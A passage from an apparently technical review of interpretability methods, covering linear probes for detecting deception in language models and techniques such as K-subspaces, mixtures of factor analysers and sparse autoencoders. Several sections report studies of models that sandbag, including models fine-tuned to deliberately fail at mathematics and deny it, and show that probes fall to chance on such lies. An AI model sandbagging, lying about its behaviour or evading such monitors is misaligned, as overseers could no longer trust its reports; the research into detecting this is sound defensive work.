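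### Several dimensions or one direction

Kumar also tested how many dimensions a probe needs, using the false answers to factual questions. Probes restricted to the first principal component of the activations scored between 0.609 and 0.804 across the four models. With three components, only the 4-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.90, at 0.963. Kumar writes that the largest model did too, but its score was 0.819. With five components, all four models scored between 0.908 and 0.990.

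The experiment shows that a good direction for detecting lies is spread over several leading principal components, not that this kind of deception needs several directions. Kumar treats the poor result with one component as further evidence against a single direction, but the first principal component need not be the best one. A logistic regression on five components also uses a single direction, a weighted sum of the five. On the full activations, a single direction scored at least 0.998 in every model.

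Kumar tested for a coherent subspace by running PCA on the differences between the honest and deceptive activations in each matched pair. He then repeated the PCA 1,000 times, flipping the signs of the differences at random each time, and counted the components in the real data whose variance exceeded the 95th percentile of the variances in the flipped data. This count, k*, was 0 in all four models when he pooled the datasets, and 0 for each dataset separately in the two models where he checked. He concludes that deception has no coherent linear subspace and that probes succeed by adding up many weak cues.

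This test probably could not have found a coherent subspace even if there was one. Uncentred PCA ignores the signs of the differences, so it gives the same variances for the flipped data as for the real data. Centring is worse because it removes whatever the real differences have in common, while the flipped data still vary strongly along that shared direction, so a perfectly consistent deception direction would give k* = 0.

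This criticism assumes that Kumar flipped whole vectors rather than single coordinates, and the results fit that assumption. The first component's variance was between 0.80 and 1.00 times the threshold in every case, including one where it accounted for 90% of the total variance. A k* of zero is therefore not good evidence for many weak cues.

Yoo and Skapars offer somewhat better evidence for that view. They had a language model describe each of the 100 role-play components and rate from 1 to 10 how well the component would detect deception elsewhere. The highest score was 6, and the descriptions of components that received it include denying instead of giving details, and hedged, defensive wording. A probe restricted to the 19 components that scored 6 twice reached 0.881 on insider-trading reports, up from 0.706, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, up from 0.606. These components seem to capture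 habits that are common in deceptive replies but sometimes appear in honest ones.

### Separate directions or a shared one

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that poor transfer between pairs of datasets doesn't rule out a general truth direction. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any of five types of truth, from definitions to ethics, worked well on the others. They scored only about 0.55 on two unusual kinds of lying. One was sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to match the user's. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements were labelled as lies because the model was expected to be dishonest. But one probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset.

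That result shows that a single direction can separate honest from deceptive replies in every dataset, but that direction could be a sum of unrelated ones. Suppose each of four kinds of deception shifts activations by 4 standard deviations, in four perpendicular directions, with the same random spread in every direction. Each shift is 2 standard deviations when measured along the sum of the four directions. A probe along that sum would have an AUROC of 0.92 for every kind, even though the four shifts are unrelated. A probe aimed at just one kind would have an AUROC of 0.998 for that kind. With sixteen such kinds, the AUROC of a probe along the sum would fall to 0.76.

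Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. To test for a shared component, one could train a probe on all kinds of deception but one and test it on the kind left out. A shared direction would still detect that kind, while a sum of unrelated directions would score near 0.5.

They also found directions specific to one dataset. After they projected out the directions shared by all the datasets or by groups of them, new probes were still accurate on the dataset they were trained on but close to chance on the others. General and specific directions can therefore coexist, as they may in refusal. Some of the specific directions could reflect how the researchers built each dataset rather than different kinds of dishonesty.

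To predict transfer, Ying and colleagues used a modified cosine similarity between two probes,

wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b),

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on the test dataset is nearly perfect, another probe can hardly do well without agreeing with it, so much of this close fit is to be expected. The measure also needs a probe trained on the target, so it can't predict performance on a kind of deception for which nobody has labelled examples.

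Yoo and Skapars searched for a subset of the 100 role-play components that would transfer. They added components one at a time, fitting probes to the role-play data and keeping the component that most improved AUROC on labelled target data. On held-out target examples, the resulting probes scored 0.929 for insider-trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. Weights learned from role-play can therefore transfer if most of the components are left out.

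But the useful components differed from target to target. In searches on the full target datasets, Yoo and Skapars selected 13 components for reports, 7 for denials and 14 for sandbagging. No component appeared in all three sets, and the sets for the two insider-trading tasks had none in common. Different sets can contain similar directions for deception, so this doesn't prove that the directions differ. Still, the experiment found a good subspace for each target rather than one that worked for all of them.

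Luikham's directions suggest that instructed and spontaneous deception share a component. At layer 35, the cosine between their difference-in-means vectors was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. Each cosine compares the two settings within one kind of deception, so neither measures how similar fabrication is to omission.

These experiments count against the extreme versions of both views. Probes carry over from role-play to denials of insider trading better than they would if every kind of deception had its own unrelated subspace. But if all kinds shared one strong direction and little else, training on one kind would be more likely to find it. The results best fit a shared component plus large components specific to each kind of deception and each dataset, though it is unclear how much of the specific components comes from the model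 and how much from the datasets.

### One probe for all kinds or a bank of probes

A developer who wants to catch several kinds of deception can train one probe on all of them, or train specialised probes and combine their scores. Natarajan and colleagues suggested the second approach but did not test it.

A bank of probes that averages its linear scores is no more flexible than a single probe, because the average is itself a linear score, with the average w and the average b. The bank is more flexible only if it combines the scores non-linearly, for example by raising an alarm whenever any probe's score is high. It can then detect two kinds of deception that shift activations in opposite directions, which a single linear probe can't do.

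Raising an alarm whenever any probe fires also produces more false alarms. If sixteen probes each flag 1% of honest replies, and their errors are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, of them. To keep the total at 1%, each probe can flag only about one honest reply in 1,600. Real probes are not independent. Natarajan and colleagues found one group of six whose scores had an average correlation of 0.85, and such probes would often raise the same false alarms. A developer can allow for this by using honest replies to set a single threshold on the highest score in the bank. The developer must first put the scores on a common scale, or the probe with the widest spread will dominate.

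Whether the stricter thresholds are worth it depends on the directions in which the different kinds of deception shift activations. For example, four kinds might shift activations in perpendicular directions, with normally distributed noise. At a total false-alarm rate of 1%, a bank of four probes would then catch about 88% of lies of each kind through the matching probe, while one probe trained on all four would catch about 37%. If all four kinds shifted activations in the same direction, a single probe would catch 95% and a bank would add nothing.

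To train a bank of specialised probes, the developer also has to know which kind of deception each example belongs to and collect enough examples of every kind. A single probe needs only the labels honest and deceptive, and it can learn any shared component from all the examples together. However, a common kind of deception can dominate its training unless the developer gives the kinds equal weight. Natarajan and colleagues limited the work of building specialised probes by reusing about 200 factual statements and changing only the system prompts.

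Both designs have trouble with kinds of deception that were absent from training. If the known kinds have a common part, one probe trained on all of them has an advantage. Suppose the directions have the form s + cₖ, as in the refusal example, with common and specific parts of equal length. A direction fitted to one kind has a cosine of 0.50 with an unseen kind, while the sum of the directions for four kinds has a cosine of 0.63, because the common part adds up faster than the specific parts. With more kinds, the cosine approaches 0.71. Without a common part, the cosine is zero no matter how many kinds are summed.

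Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every dataset they tested it on, so its success doesn't show how large this advantage is in practice. They warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on lies that came from training rather than a prompt. They fine-tuned two Qwen models into thirteen versions that hid a behaviour, such as deliberately failing at mathematics, and denied it when asked. The models' written reasoning showed that they knew the denials were false. On these lies, two existing types of detector, one of them a linear probe, had median balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.50. A new probe, trained on the model's answers to a follow-up question about whether it had lied, reached 0.65. All three had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies in the original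 models. Some of the drop may come from thresholds that no longer fitted, but the same problem would affect a monitor in use.

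## How a union of subspaces is defined and fitted

Researchers with data labelled by mode can fit a union of subspaces by running PCA on each mode separately, as Sharma and colleagues did for their refusal categories. Without labels, they have to find the groups and the subspaces together. Vidal, Ma and Sastry (2012), in *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because they need the groups to find the subspaces with PCA, but need the subspaces to assign each point to the nearest one. Most methods for solving it come from statistics and computer vision.

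### The formal model

A union of K affine subspaces has a centre μₖ and a matrix Uₖ for each subspace k. The columns of Uₖ are rₖ perpendicular unit vectors, where rₖ is the rank of that subspace. The model describes an activation h as

h = μₖ + Uₖz + e,

where k is the label of one subspace, z holds rₖ coordinates and e is the residual. An activation lies in the union if e is zero for at least one label.

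A union of subspaces can be compared with one pooled subspace that contains all of them. For ten independent five-dimensional subspaces through the origin, the pooled subspace is their sum, and both models store fifty directions. If each subspace has its own centre, the union stores fifty directions and ten centres, or sixty vectors. A pooled affine subspace needs only one centre but up to nine more directions to reach the other centres, so it also stores up to sixty vectors.

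The pooled subspace contains the whole union, so its residual is never larger than the union's, and a union can't do better when the two are compared only on residuals at equal storage. The union has two advantages. It represents each activation with a label and five coordinates instead of up to 59 coordinates, and it describes more tightly where activations lie.

Vidal and colleagues express this tighter description with polynomials. In the earlier example, refusals lay on the first axis of a three-dimensional space and flattering replies on the second. Points in the plane through both lines satisfy x₃ = 0. Points in the union also satisfy x₁x₂ = 0, because each has a zero in one of its first two coordinates. At the blend (2, 2, 0), x₁x₂ is 4, so the point lies in the plane but not in the union.

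Vidal and colleagues fit such polynomials to all the data at once and recover the subspaces from their derivatives, without guessing the groups first. However, the number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree. A quadratic polynomial in 4,096 variables has about 8.4 million coefficients, and ten subspaces need polynomials of degree ten. Vidal and colleagues therefore project high-dimensional data into a smaller space first.

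### K-subspaces

The K-subspaces method adapts K-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around centres, so that it groups them around subspaces instead. It alternates between the two halves of the chicken-and-egg problem:

1. Choose K starting subspaces.
2. Assign each activation to the subspace that leaves the smallest residual.
3. Refit each subspace by running PCA on the activations in its group.
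4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no activation changes group.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase the total squared residual, so the method eventually converges. In *Convergence and Recovery Guarantees of the K-Subspaces Method for Subspace Clustering*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) note that the computation per round grows linearly with the number of points, which makes the method practical for large datasets. They study subspaces through the origin. For affine subspaces, step 3 also sets each centre to the mean of its group.

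Suppose we run K-subspaces on the refusals and flattering replies, starting with one line along (2, 1, 0) and another along (1, 2, 0). The refusal (3, 0, 0) has squared length 9. The first line captures 80% of this and leaves a residual of 1.8, while the second leaves 7.2. Every refusal therefore joins the first group, and by symmetry every flattering reply joins the second. PCA on each group then returns the correct axis, and the next round changes neither the groups nor the lines.

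The point (2, 2, 0) is 2 units from both fitted lines, so each line leaves half of the point's squared length unexplained. K-subspaces would still label this point, because step 2 assigns every point to a subspace. To flag it as fitting neither mode, a researcher has to set a limit on the residual, such as the 99th percentile for held-out activations.

Points near the crossing have the opposite problem, because they fit both lines. Suppose positions along each line have a standard deviation of 2, and normally distributed noise moves points off the line with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each perpendicular direction. The method labels a point a refusal if its first coordinate is larger in absolute value than its second. When a refusal's first coordinate is 1, noise almost never makes the second coordinate larger. At 0.3, this happens 32% of the time. Overall, about 9% of activations get the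 wrong label even if the researcher knows both lines exactly. The error would shrink if the two modes had well-separated centres.

K-subspaces can also converge to a poor local optimum. Suppose the lines are 60 degrees apart, and one starting line lies along their bisector while the other is perpendicular to the plane that contains them. All activations are closer to the bisector, so K-subspaces assigns them all to it and leaves the second line empty. PCA on the full group then returns the bisector again. The fit leaves 25% of the variance unexplained, although two correctly placed lines would leave none. Restarting the empty line somewhere else would fix this case, but other local optima have no empty group and so are harder to detect.

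Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method finds the correct groups if the starting groups are close enough to them. It then needs on the order of log log N rounds for N points. To get a good start, they link pairs of points whose inner product is large in absolute value and cluster the resulting graph. Their proof assumes noiseless points of length 1, spread evenly over directions within each subspace, so it excludes the ambiguous points near a crossing.

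### Sparse subspace clustering

Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, find the groups without first guessing any subspaces. They write each point as a combination of the other points, choosing the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours combinations of only a few points. A point in a five-dimensional subspace needs only about five others from the same subspace, so ideally the coefficients on all the remaining points are zero.

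In the example, the refusal (2, 0, 0) is two thirds of the refusal (3, 0, 0). Including a flattering reply would add a second coordinate that another flattering reply would have to cancel, which makes the sum larger. Elhamifar and Vidal then build a graph that links two points if the combination for either one includes the other, with stronger links for larger coefficients. Spectral clustering splits the graph into groups where its links are weakest, and PCA on each group gives the subspaces. The combination for a blend such as (2, 2, 0) would include points from both lines and so link the two groups.

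For data without noise, they prove that points from different subspaces never get linked if the subspaces are independent and the points in each subspace span it. Subspaces are independent if their ranks add up to the rank of their sum. Three lines in a plane are not independent, because their ranks add up to three but their sum has rank two. For subspaces like these, which meet only at the origin, points from different subspaces still never get linked if the points are well spread within each subspace and the angles between subspaces are large enough relative to that spread.

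Behavioural modes may well violate both conditions. The sycophancy personas of Jain and colleagues shared a dominant direction, and subspaces that share a direction meet along a line. Wang and colleagues cite later proofs that allow such overlap, but point out that avoiding false links does not guarantee correct groups. The points of one subspace may fall into several disconnected pieces, which the clustering step could mistake for separate modes.

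Treating an affine subspace as part of a linear subspace with one more dimension can make distinct subspaces indistinguishable. Elhamifar and Vidal give the example of the parallel lines x = −1 and x = 1 in a plane, which both become the whole plane once they have to include the origin. Requiring each point's coefficients to add up to 1 avoids this problem, which matters for modes that differ mainly in their offsets.

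Elhamifar and Vidal tested the method on 155 videos with two or three moving objects, where the tracked points of each object lie close to a subspace of at most four dimensions. It misclassified 2.18% of points on average, although the smallest angle between two objects' subspaces was always below 10 degrees. But they gave the algorithm the number of objects, and activations rarely lie so close to subspaces with so few dimensions. Even within a single scientific field, Saglam and colleagues often needed hundreds of directions to capture 90% of the variance in the larger models' activations.

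The method is also expensive, because every point could use every other point. For 100,000 activations, that means up to ten billion coefficients.

### Probabilistic mixtures

A probabilistic mixture replaces the hard assignments of K-subspaces with probabilities. Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, describe the data with the density

p(h) = Σₖ πₖ N(h; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ).

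Here N is the normal density with the given mean and covariance, and πₖ is the share of the data that component k generates. The columns of Wₖ span the component's subspace, and their lengths determine how widely the data spread along it. The diagonal matrix Ψ is the covariance of independent noise in each coordinate, so the density falls off away from each subspace. *From Directions to Regions* fits this density to language model activations.

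The posterior probability that component k generated an activation, which statisticians call its responsibility, is

Rₖ(h) = πₖ N(h; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)/p(h).

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm computes these responsibilities and then refits each component to all the data, weighting each activation by its responsibility. It repeats the two steps until the likelihood of the data stops rising. Like K-subspaces, it can stop at a local optimum.

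*Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers* (Tipping and Bishop, 1999) uses noise of equal variance σₖ² in every direction. The refit then amounts to PCA on the weighted data, so the method is closely related to K-subspaces. The paper shows that the exponent of each component's density depends on the squared residual divided by σₖ², plus a term that grows as the activation moves away from the centre within the subspace. K-subspaces ignores that distance, but the mixture may assign an activation that lies exactly on one mode's subspace to a nearer mode if it is far enough from the first mode's centre.

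In the example with the two perpendicular lines, suppose the variance is 4 along each line and 0.09 across it. The activation (2, 0.1, 0) is then almost certainly a refusal. The activation (0.3, 0.1, 0) is close to where the lines cross, and has only a 61% probability of being a refusal.

The blend (2, 2, 0) and the crossing point (0, 0, 0) both get a probability of exactly 50% for each component. The crossing point fits both components well, while the blend fits neither and has a density less than a billionth of that at the crossing point. The probabilities express uncertainty about the label, not how much of each behaviour an activation contains, so a researcher has to look at the density to detect blends.

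Tipping and Bishop compared their mixture with a hard-assignment method by Kambhatla and Leen, which works like K-subspaces with centres. The hard method usually had a lower reconstruction error on the training data, as expected, since it minimises that error. The exception was a set of oil pipeline measurements that form several separate clusters. The hard method often fitted one plane through parts of several of these clusters and had a larger error than the mixture. The mixture's error usually grew by a smaller proportion on new data. Tipping and Bishop attribute this to soft assignment, which lets points from neighbouring groups also influence each component.

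### Choosing the number and the ranks

Adding a subspace can't increase the smallest achievable total residual on the training data, because each activation can still be assigned to any of the earlier subspaces. An affine subspace of rank five can pass exactly through any six points, so a hundred of them can fit any 600 activations perfectly, even if the activations are noise.

The number of subspaces and their ranks also depend on each other. Ranks that are too low may split one mode into several pieces, as when two lines are fitted to a round cloud of points in a plane, while ranks that are too high may merge modes. For example, if activations lie on four perpendicular lines and a researcher fits two planes, the lines can be paired in three ways. All three fit perfectly, so the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

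Wang and colleagues set each group's rank at the largest drop between successive variances in its PCA. This works well when the variance falls suddenly to near zero. If it declines smoothly, the largest drop may come after the first component, which gives a rank of one. Sparse subspace clustering can in principle estimate the number of subspaces by counting the connected components of its graph, but Elhamifar and Vidal say such estimates are often unreliable when the data are noisy.

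Ghahramani and Hinton suggest fitting mixtures with different numbers of components and different ranks, then keeping the one that gives held-out data the highest likelihood. In *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, Ghahramani and Beal instead infer the number of components and the rank of each during the fit. They approximately average over the possible parameter values rather than choosing the best ones, which counteracts the advantage of larger models.

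Local optima make these choices harder, since a model with more subspaces may look worse only because of an unlucky start. The usual remedy is to fit each model many times from different starting points and keep the best fit. Tipping and Bishop used 100 runs in their comparisons. A better starting point also helps, and Vidal and colleagues report that starting K-subspaces or EM from their polynomial solution improved performance by about 50% over random starts. If several of the best runs fit almost equally well but group the activations differently, the groups are not a sound basis for claims about modes.

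A rare mode may not get its own subspace, because these methods minimise a total over all activations. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 activations come from a common mode, with an average squared residual of 1, and the other 100 come from a rare mode, with an average of 2.5. Adding a subspace for the rare mode could lower its average to 1, which would reduce the total by 150. Using that subspace to split the common mode might lower the common mode's average by only 2%, but this would reduce the total by 198. The fit would therefore split the common mode and leave the rare one without its own subspace. If the rare behaviour is the one that matters, such as deception, researchers can collect more examples of it, give those examples more weight, or label them and fit their subspace separately.

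Even a stable fit may find groups unrelated to behaviour. If topic affects the activations more than the difference between refusing and flattering does, the best grouping will probably be by topic. Comparing the groups with labels not used in the fit can reveal this.

### A fair comparison with one subspace

A union should outperform a single subspace on held-out data as well as on the data used to fit it. Tipping and Bishop illustrate the danger of overfitting with eight-component mixtures fitted to 100 noisy points along a spiral. The mixture with unrestricted covariances had a higher average log-likelihood than the mixture with rank-one components on the training points (−1.47 versus −1.65), but a lower one on new points (−3.09 versus −2.37). For language models, the held-out prompts should also use different templates and topics from the training prompts, because near-copies would be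 a weak test.

For a fair comparison, the single subspace also needs about as many parameters as the mixture. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a mixture of ten of Tipping and Bishop's components, each of rank ten, has about 450,000 parameters. A single component of rank ten has about a tenth as many, and would need a rank of about 110 to match the mixture.

If the aim is compression, the number of bits per activation matters too. Tipping and Bishop compressed a photograph with a single four-dimensional subspace and with a mixture of twelve. They fitted both models to the left half, tested them on the right half and allowed both the same number of bits, including the bits needed for the mixture's labels. The normalised error was 0.071 for the single subspace and 0.057 for the mixture. This is a fair test of compression, but the mixture had about twelve times as many parameters.

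A better fit to held-out data at an equal budget is not enough to show that there are several modes. The table compares the two perpendicular lines with a round, normally distributed cloud in the same plane, with the same mean and covariance. It gives the share of variance that the best fit of each kind explains, ignoring noise.

| Data | One line | Two lines | One plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular lines | 50% | 100% | 100% |
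| Round cloud | 50% | 82% | 100% |

A second line raises the explained share for the round cloud from 50% to 82%, although the cloud contains only one mode. The share rises because each point is assigned to the nearer of the two lines, so the gain isn't overfitting and would persist on new data. The same gain on real activations would therefore not be evidence of two modes.

To control for this effect, a researcher can generate synthetic data with one true subspace by drawing points from a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The researcher then fits both models to these points and measures how much better the union fits than the single subspace. The real activations show signs of structure beyond their covariance only if the union improves the fit clearly more on them than on the synthetic data.

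Held-out likelihood is a better measure here than explained variance, because a model scores lower if it spreads probability over blends that never occur. For the two noisy lines described earlier, a mixture of two lines has an average log-likelihood at least 0.53 higher than the best single normal distribution, even though a plane leaves smaller residuals. For the round cloud, no mixture can have a higher average log-likelihood on new data than the single normal distribution.

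But a mixture can have a higher likelihood even when the activations don't form separate modes. Tipping and Bishop fitted twelve flat components to points on a hemisphere, and each component approximated one patch of the smooth surface. A mixture could also fit better if activations lie on a curved surface or include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts.

### Clustering the directions of a sparse autoencoder

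*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, April 2026) used K-subspaces to cluster the 16,384 dictionary directions of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, rather than the model's activations. The aim was to find groups of latents that might jointly represent one variable. Levinson ran the method with 512 and with 768 subspaces.

The variable he was looking for is a belief over several hidden states. In earlier experiments, small transformers trained on sequences from a process with hidden states encoded the probabilities of those states in their activations as a position in a simplex. With three states, the simplex is a triangle in which each corner represents certainty about one state and points inside represent uncertainty.

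Levinson first tested the procedure on a small transformer trained on five such processes at once. With the best settings, the procedure found a separate cluster for each process. The clusters explained 31% to 89% of the variance in the corresponding beliefs, and 61% on average.

In Gemma, he fitted a simplex to what each cluster of latents contributes to the residual stream, and selected thirteen clusters whose simplexes had three or four corners. He also divided the latents at random into clusters of the same sizes and applied the same selection. Three of these random clusters passed and served as controls.

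His main test was whether an activation's position in the simplex predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than any single latent in the cluster. If it doesn't, the simplex may only reflect latents that each respond to a different context. Five of the thirteen clusters passed near the corners or in the interior, and two of those passed in both. None of the three controls passed according to the results table, but the table's caption mentions one that did.

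This difference is weaker evidence than it may seem. If five of sixteen clusters pass regardless of whether they are real, all three controls fail about 29% of the time. The test also favours the simplex, because a position in a triangle consists of two numbers computed from all the latents, while the competing prediction uses only one latent. Comparing the position with the best pair of latents would show whether the simplex matters or whether two numbers just predict better than one. Levinson acknowledges that the 26-latent cluster with the clearest result might combine several overlapping distinctions instead of representing one belief.

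Levinson also tried to steer the model towards particular corners. The highest score, 0.419, came from a cluster of six latents that seems to distinguish first, second and third person. It was the only cluster that both passed the prediction test and qualified for the steering test. But one of the random controls scored 0.358, higher than every other real cluster. The six-latent cluster's advantage in prediction also disappeared in the interior of the simplex. Levinson presents the results as preliminary evidence from one layer of one model, and does not claim to have shown that Gemma tracks beliefs in this way.

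The study shows that K-subspaces can group thousands of SAE directions, but it doesn't test whether a union describes activations better than one subspace. About 68 latents are active at once in this SAE, and they can belong to many clusters. An activation is a sum of many dictionary directions, so even if those directions lie in a union of small subspaces, the activation need not lie in any one of the subspaces.

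## Sparse dictionaries and sums of subspaces as alternatives

A union with one subspace per mode leaves out activations that combine modes, such as those for a flattering refusal in French. To include them, it needs a separate piece for every combination. Suppose each mode, when on, adds a fixed shift to the activation and some variation along its own directions. K modes then have up to 2ᴷ combinations, each with its own centre. With ten modes, the union needs up to 1,024 pieces, while a sum of subspaces needs only ten parts.

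Fitting the extra pieces also takes more data. If each of the three modes is on independently in 10% of activations, all three are on together in 0.1%, or about ten activations in 10,000. A union has to fit a piece to those ten, and it estimates the shift for French separately in each of the four combinations that include French. A sum estimates that shift once, from about a thousand French activations, and can predict where flattering French refusals lie even if the data contain none. The prediction is wrong if the modes interact, for example if flattery shifts the activation differently in a refusal than in an answer.

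### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes

Researchers who have no labels for the modes can try to learn the parts of a sum with a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder multiplies an activation h by a matrix E, which gives one number for each latent, and then sets negative numbers to zero, an operation called ReLU. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its number and adds up the results. If the directions are the columns of a matrix D, the reconstruction is D ReLU(Eh). Engels and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises, summed over all activations, as

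‖h − D ReLU(Eh)‖² + λ‖ReLU(Eh)‖₀.

The first term is the squared residual. In the second, ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero latents, so each active latent adds λ to the loss. Gradient descent can't minimize this count directly because it changes in jumps, so researchers train with a smoother penalty.

A sparse autoencoder usually has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so its directions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose the encoder and decoder use the same three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. An activation equal to one of them has a dot product of 1 with that vector and −0.5 with the other two. After the ReLU, only the right latent is active, and the reconstruction is exact. An activation equal to the sum of two of the vectors has dot products of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right two latents are active, but the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. Three features can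 therefore share two dimensions without loss if they occur one at a time, but this encoder makes errors when they occur together.

### One dictionary as a union of many subspaces

A dictionary with no limit on the number of active latents can usually represent any activation, so it doesn't restrict where activations lie. Sparsity restricts them to a union of subspaces. For example, if exactly two of eight latents are active at a time, each pair's directions span a plane, and the possible activations lie in a union of 8 × 7/2 = 28 planes.

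Each of the eight directions belongs to seven of these planes, so the dictionary stores only eight directions, while 28 unrelated planes would need 56. Larger dictionaries define far more subspaces. The autoencoder that Levinson clustered has 16,384 latents, of which about 68 are active at once. There are about 10¹⁹⁰ ways to choose 68 of them, which is too many subspaces for any method to fit separately.

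The ReLU also makes each piece smaller than a subspace. Weights can't be negative, so two active directions produce only the wedge between them, and the 28 planes become 28 wedges. Each wedge is a polyhedral cone, like the cones of refusal directions. A line through the origin therefore needs two latents, one for each half. If true statements lie on one side of the origin and false ones on the other, a sparse autoencoder represents truth with two latents, and nothing in the dictionary links them.

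Sharing directions has drawbacks. A dictionary that lets two latents be active at once also allows blends of refusal and flattery, even if no reply ever both refuses and flatters. A mode that varies along five directions needs at least five latents, and the researcher has to work out afterwards that they belong together.

### Gaps between the pieces

Sparse combinations leave most of activation space empty, so some interpretability researchers call it "spiky". With eight directions in three dimensions, the possible activations form eight rays if one direction is active at a time and 28 flat wedges if two are. They fill solid regions only when three are active. A language model probably has a softer limit, such as 80 to 120 active features, but each activation would still lie in a piece with about a hundred dimensions in a space of thousands.

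If this picture is right, a point between two activations is usually unlike anything the network produces. For example, if two activations have 100 active features each and share 20, the point halfway between them has 180, far above the normal range. Steering should have the same problem, moving an activation to where the network produces no activations unless the steering vector is a combination of features that are already active.

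The picture also predicts that a probe along one feature should score close to zero on most tokens and much higher on a few. Where the feature is absent, the score should come only from interference by other features. In 4,096 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in size, so a hundred other features of strength 1 would add up to a typical score of 10/64, or 0.16, compared with 1 for the feature itself.

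In practice, probes give sizeable scores on most tokens. One possible reason is that a trained probe combines many features, as Yoo and Skapars' deception probes seemed to. Another is that the feature is always active in the contexts researchers test, although ordinary instructions unrelated to the concept also get such scores. Models also often tolerate random changes to their activations, which is puzzling because most such changes should lead into empty space, though later layers might correct small errors. Until someone explains these observations, the spiky picture is a reasonable deduction from sparse features but not an established description of activation space.

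### Features that need more than one dimension

A dictionary normally treats each feature as a single direction, which suits a feature that varies only in strength. Engels and colleagues define when a feature needs more dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either independent (separable) or never active together (a mixture).

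Three sets of points in a plane illustrate the definition. All have mean zero and a variance of 2 in every direction, so PCA can't distinguish them. Two perpendicular lines, like those for refusals and flattering replies, form a mixture, because one coordinate is always zero. A round, normally distributed cloud is separable, because its coordinates are independent. Only the third set, a circle of radius 2, is irreducible. Its coordinates depend on each other however we rotate it (if the first is 1, the second must be 1.73 or −1.73), and no line contains more than a tiny share of its points.

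Real activations rarely fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is the mutual information between the coordinates (how much you can learn about one from the other), minimized over rotations, which is zero for a separable feature. The second is the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around any one line. That share would be at least 50% for the two perpendicular lines, but only about 29% for seven weekdays spaced evenly around a circle, because no line passes through more than two of the seven.

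They clustered the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders to find candidates. Two directions are enough to span the plane of a circle, but most points on the circle would then need both latents, so the sparsity penalty favours many directions spread around the plane, each covering a small arc. Seven latents, one per weekday, could reconstruct the weekday circle with only one active at a time. A researcher who looked at these latents one by one would see seven unrelated features and miss the order of the days. Directions for neighbouring arcs have high cosine similarities, so clustering can group them.

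In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found clusters in which days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in the correct order. The three clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component corresponded to how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape resembles a cone's surface.

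They then tested whether models use the circles by giving three models 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would get right, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a question about the other day. When they moved activations to positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the angle. These results are good evidence that the models use the position on the circle to represent the day when calculating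 the answer.

The plane found by clustering dictionary directions also transferred better across layers than a plane fitted directly to activations from the task. Both planes came from layer 8 of Mistral. At layer 6, interventions in the clustered plane still made the model clearly prefer the new day's answer, while interventions in the directly fitted plane left it with about equal preference for the old and new answers.

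Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable irreducible features. They don't know whether such features are rare or whether their search misses them, for instance because most have more than two dimensions. Their clearest examples represent calendar terms, so it remains open whether behaviours such as refusal or deception have irreducible features.

### Orthogonal blocks without labels

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, combine a union with a sum. They suppose that features come in groups. Features in the same group exclude each other, as French and German do, while different groups vary independently. An activation is a sum of features, at most one from each group. If every activation has one of three languages, one of four kinds of reply and one of five tones, a union needs 60 pieces, while the grouped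 model needs 12 features.

Huang and Hahn argue that a network should store different groups of features in perpendicular subspaces, because features from different groups occur together and would otherwise interfere. Features within a group can overlap, like the three vectors 120 degrees apart. To test this, they trained a small network to store two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions. The groups ended up perpendicular, with about five dimensions each. The separation weakened when each group was inactive 75% of the time, as expected if co-occurrence causes it.

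Their method for finding such subspaces, neighbour distance minimisation, needs only activations:

1. Rotate all activations with an orthogonal matrix R and split the new coordinates into small blocks of equal size.
2. In each block, find each activation's nearest neighbour among a large sample.
3. Adjust R to reduce the average distance to these neighbours.
4. From time to time, estimate the mutual information between blocks and merge pairs that remain strongly dependent.
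5. Stop when no pair exceeds a set threshold.

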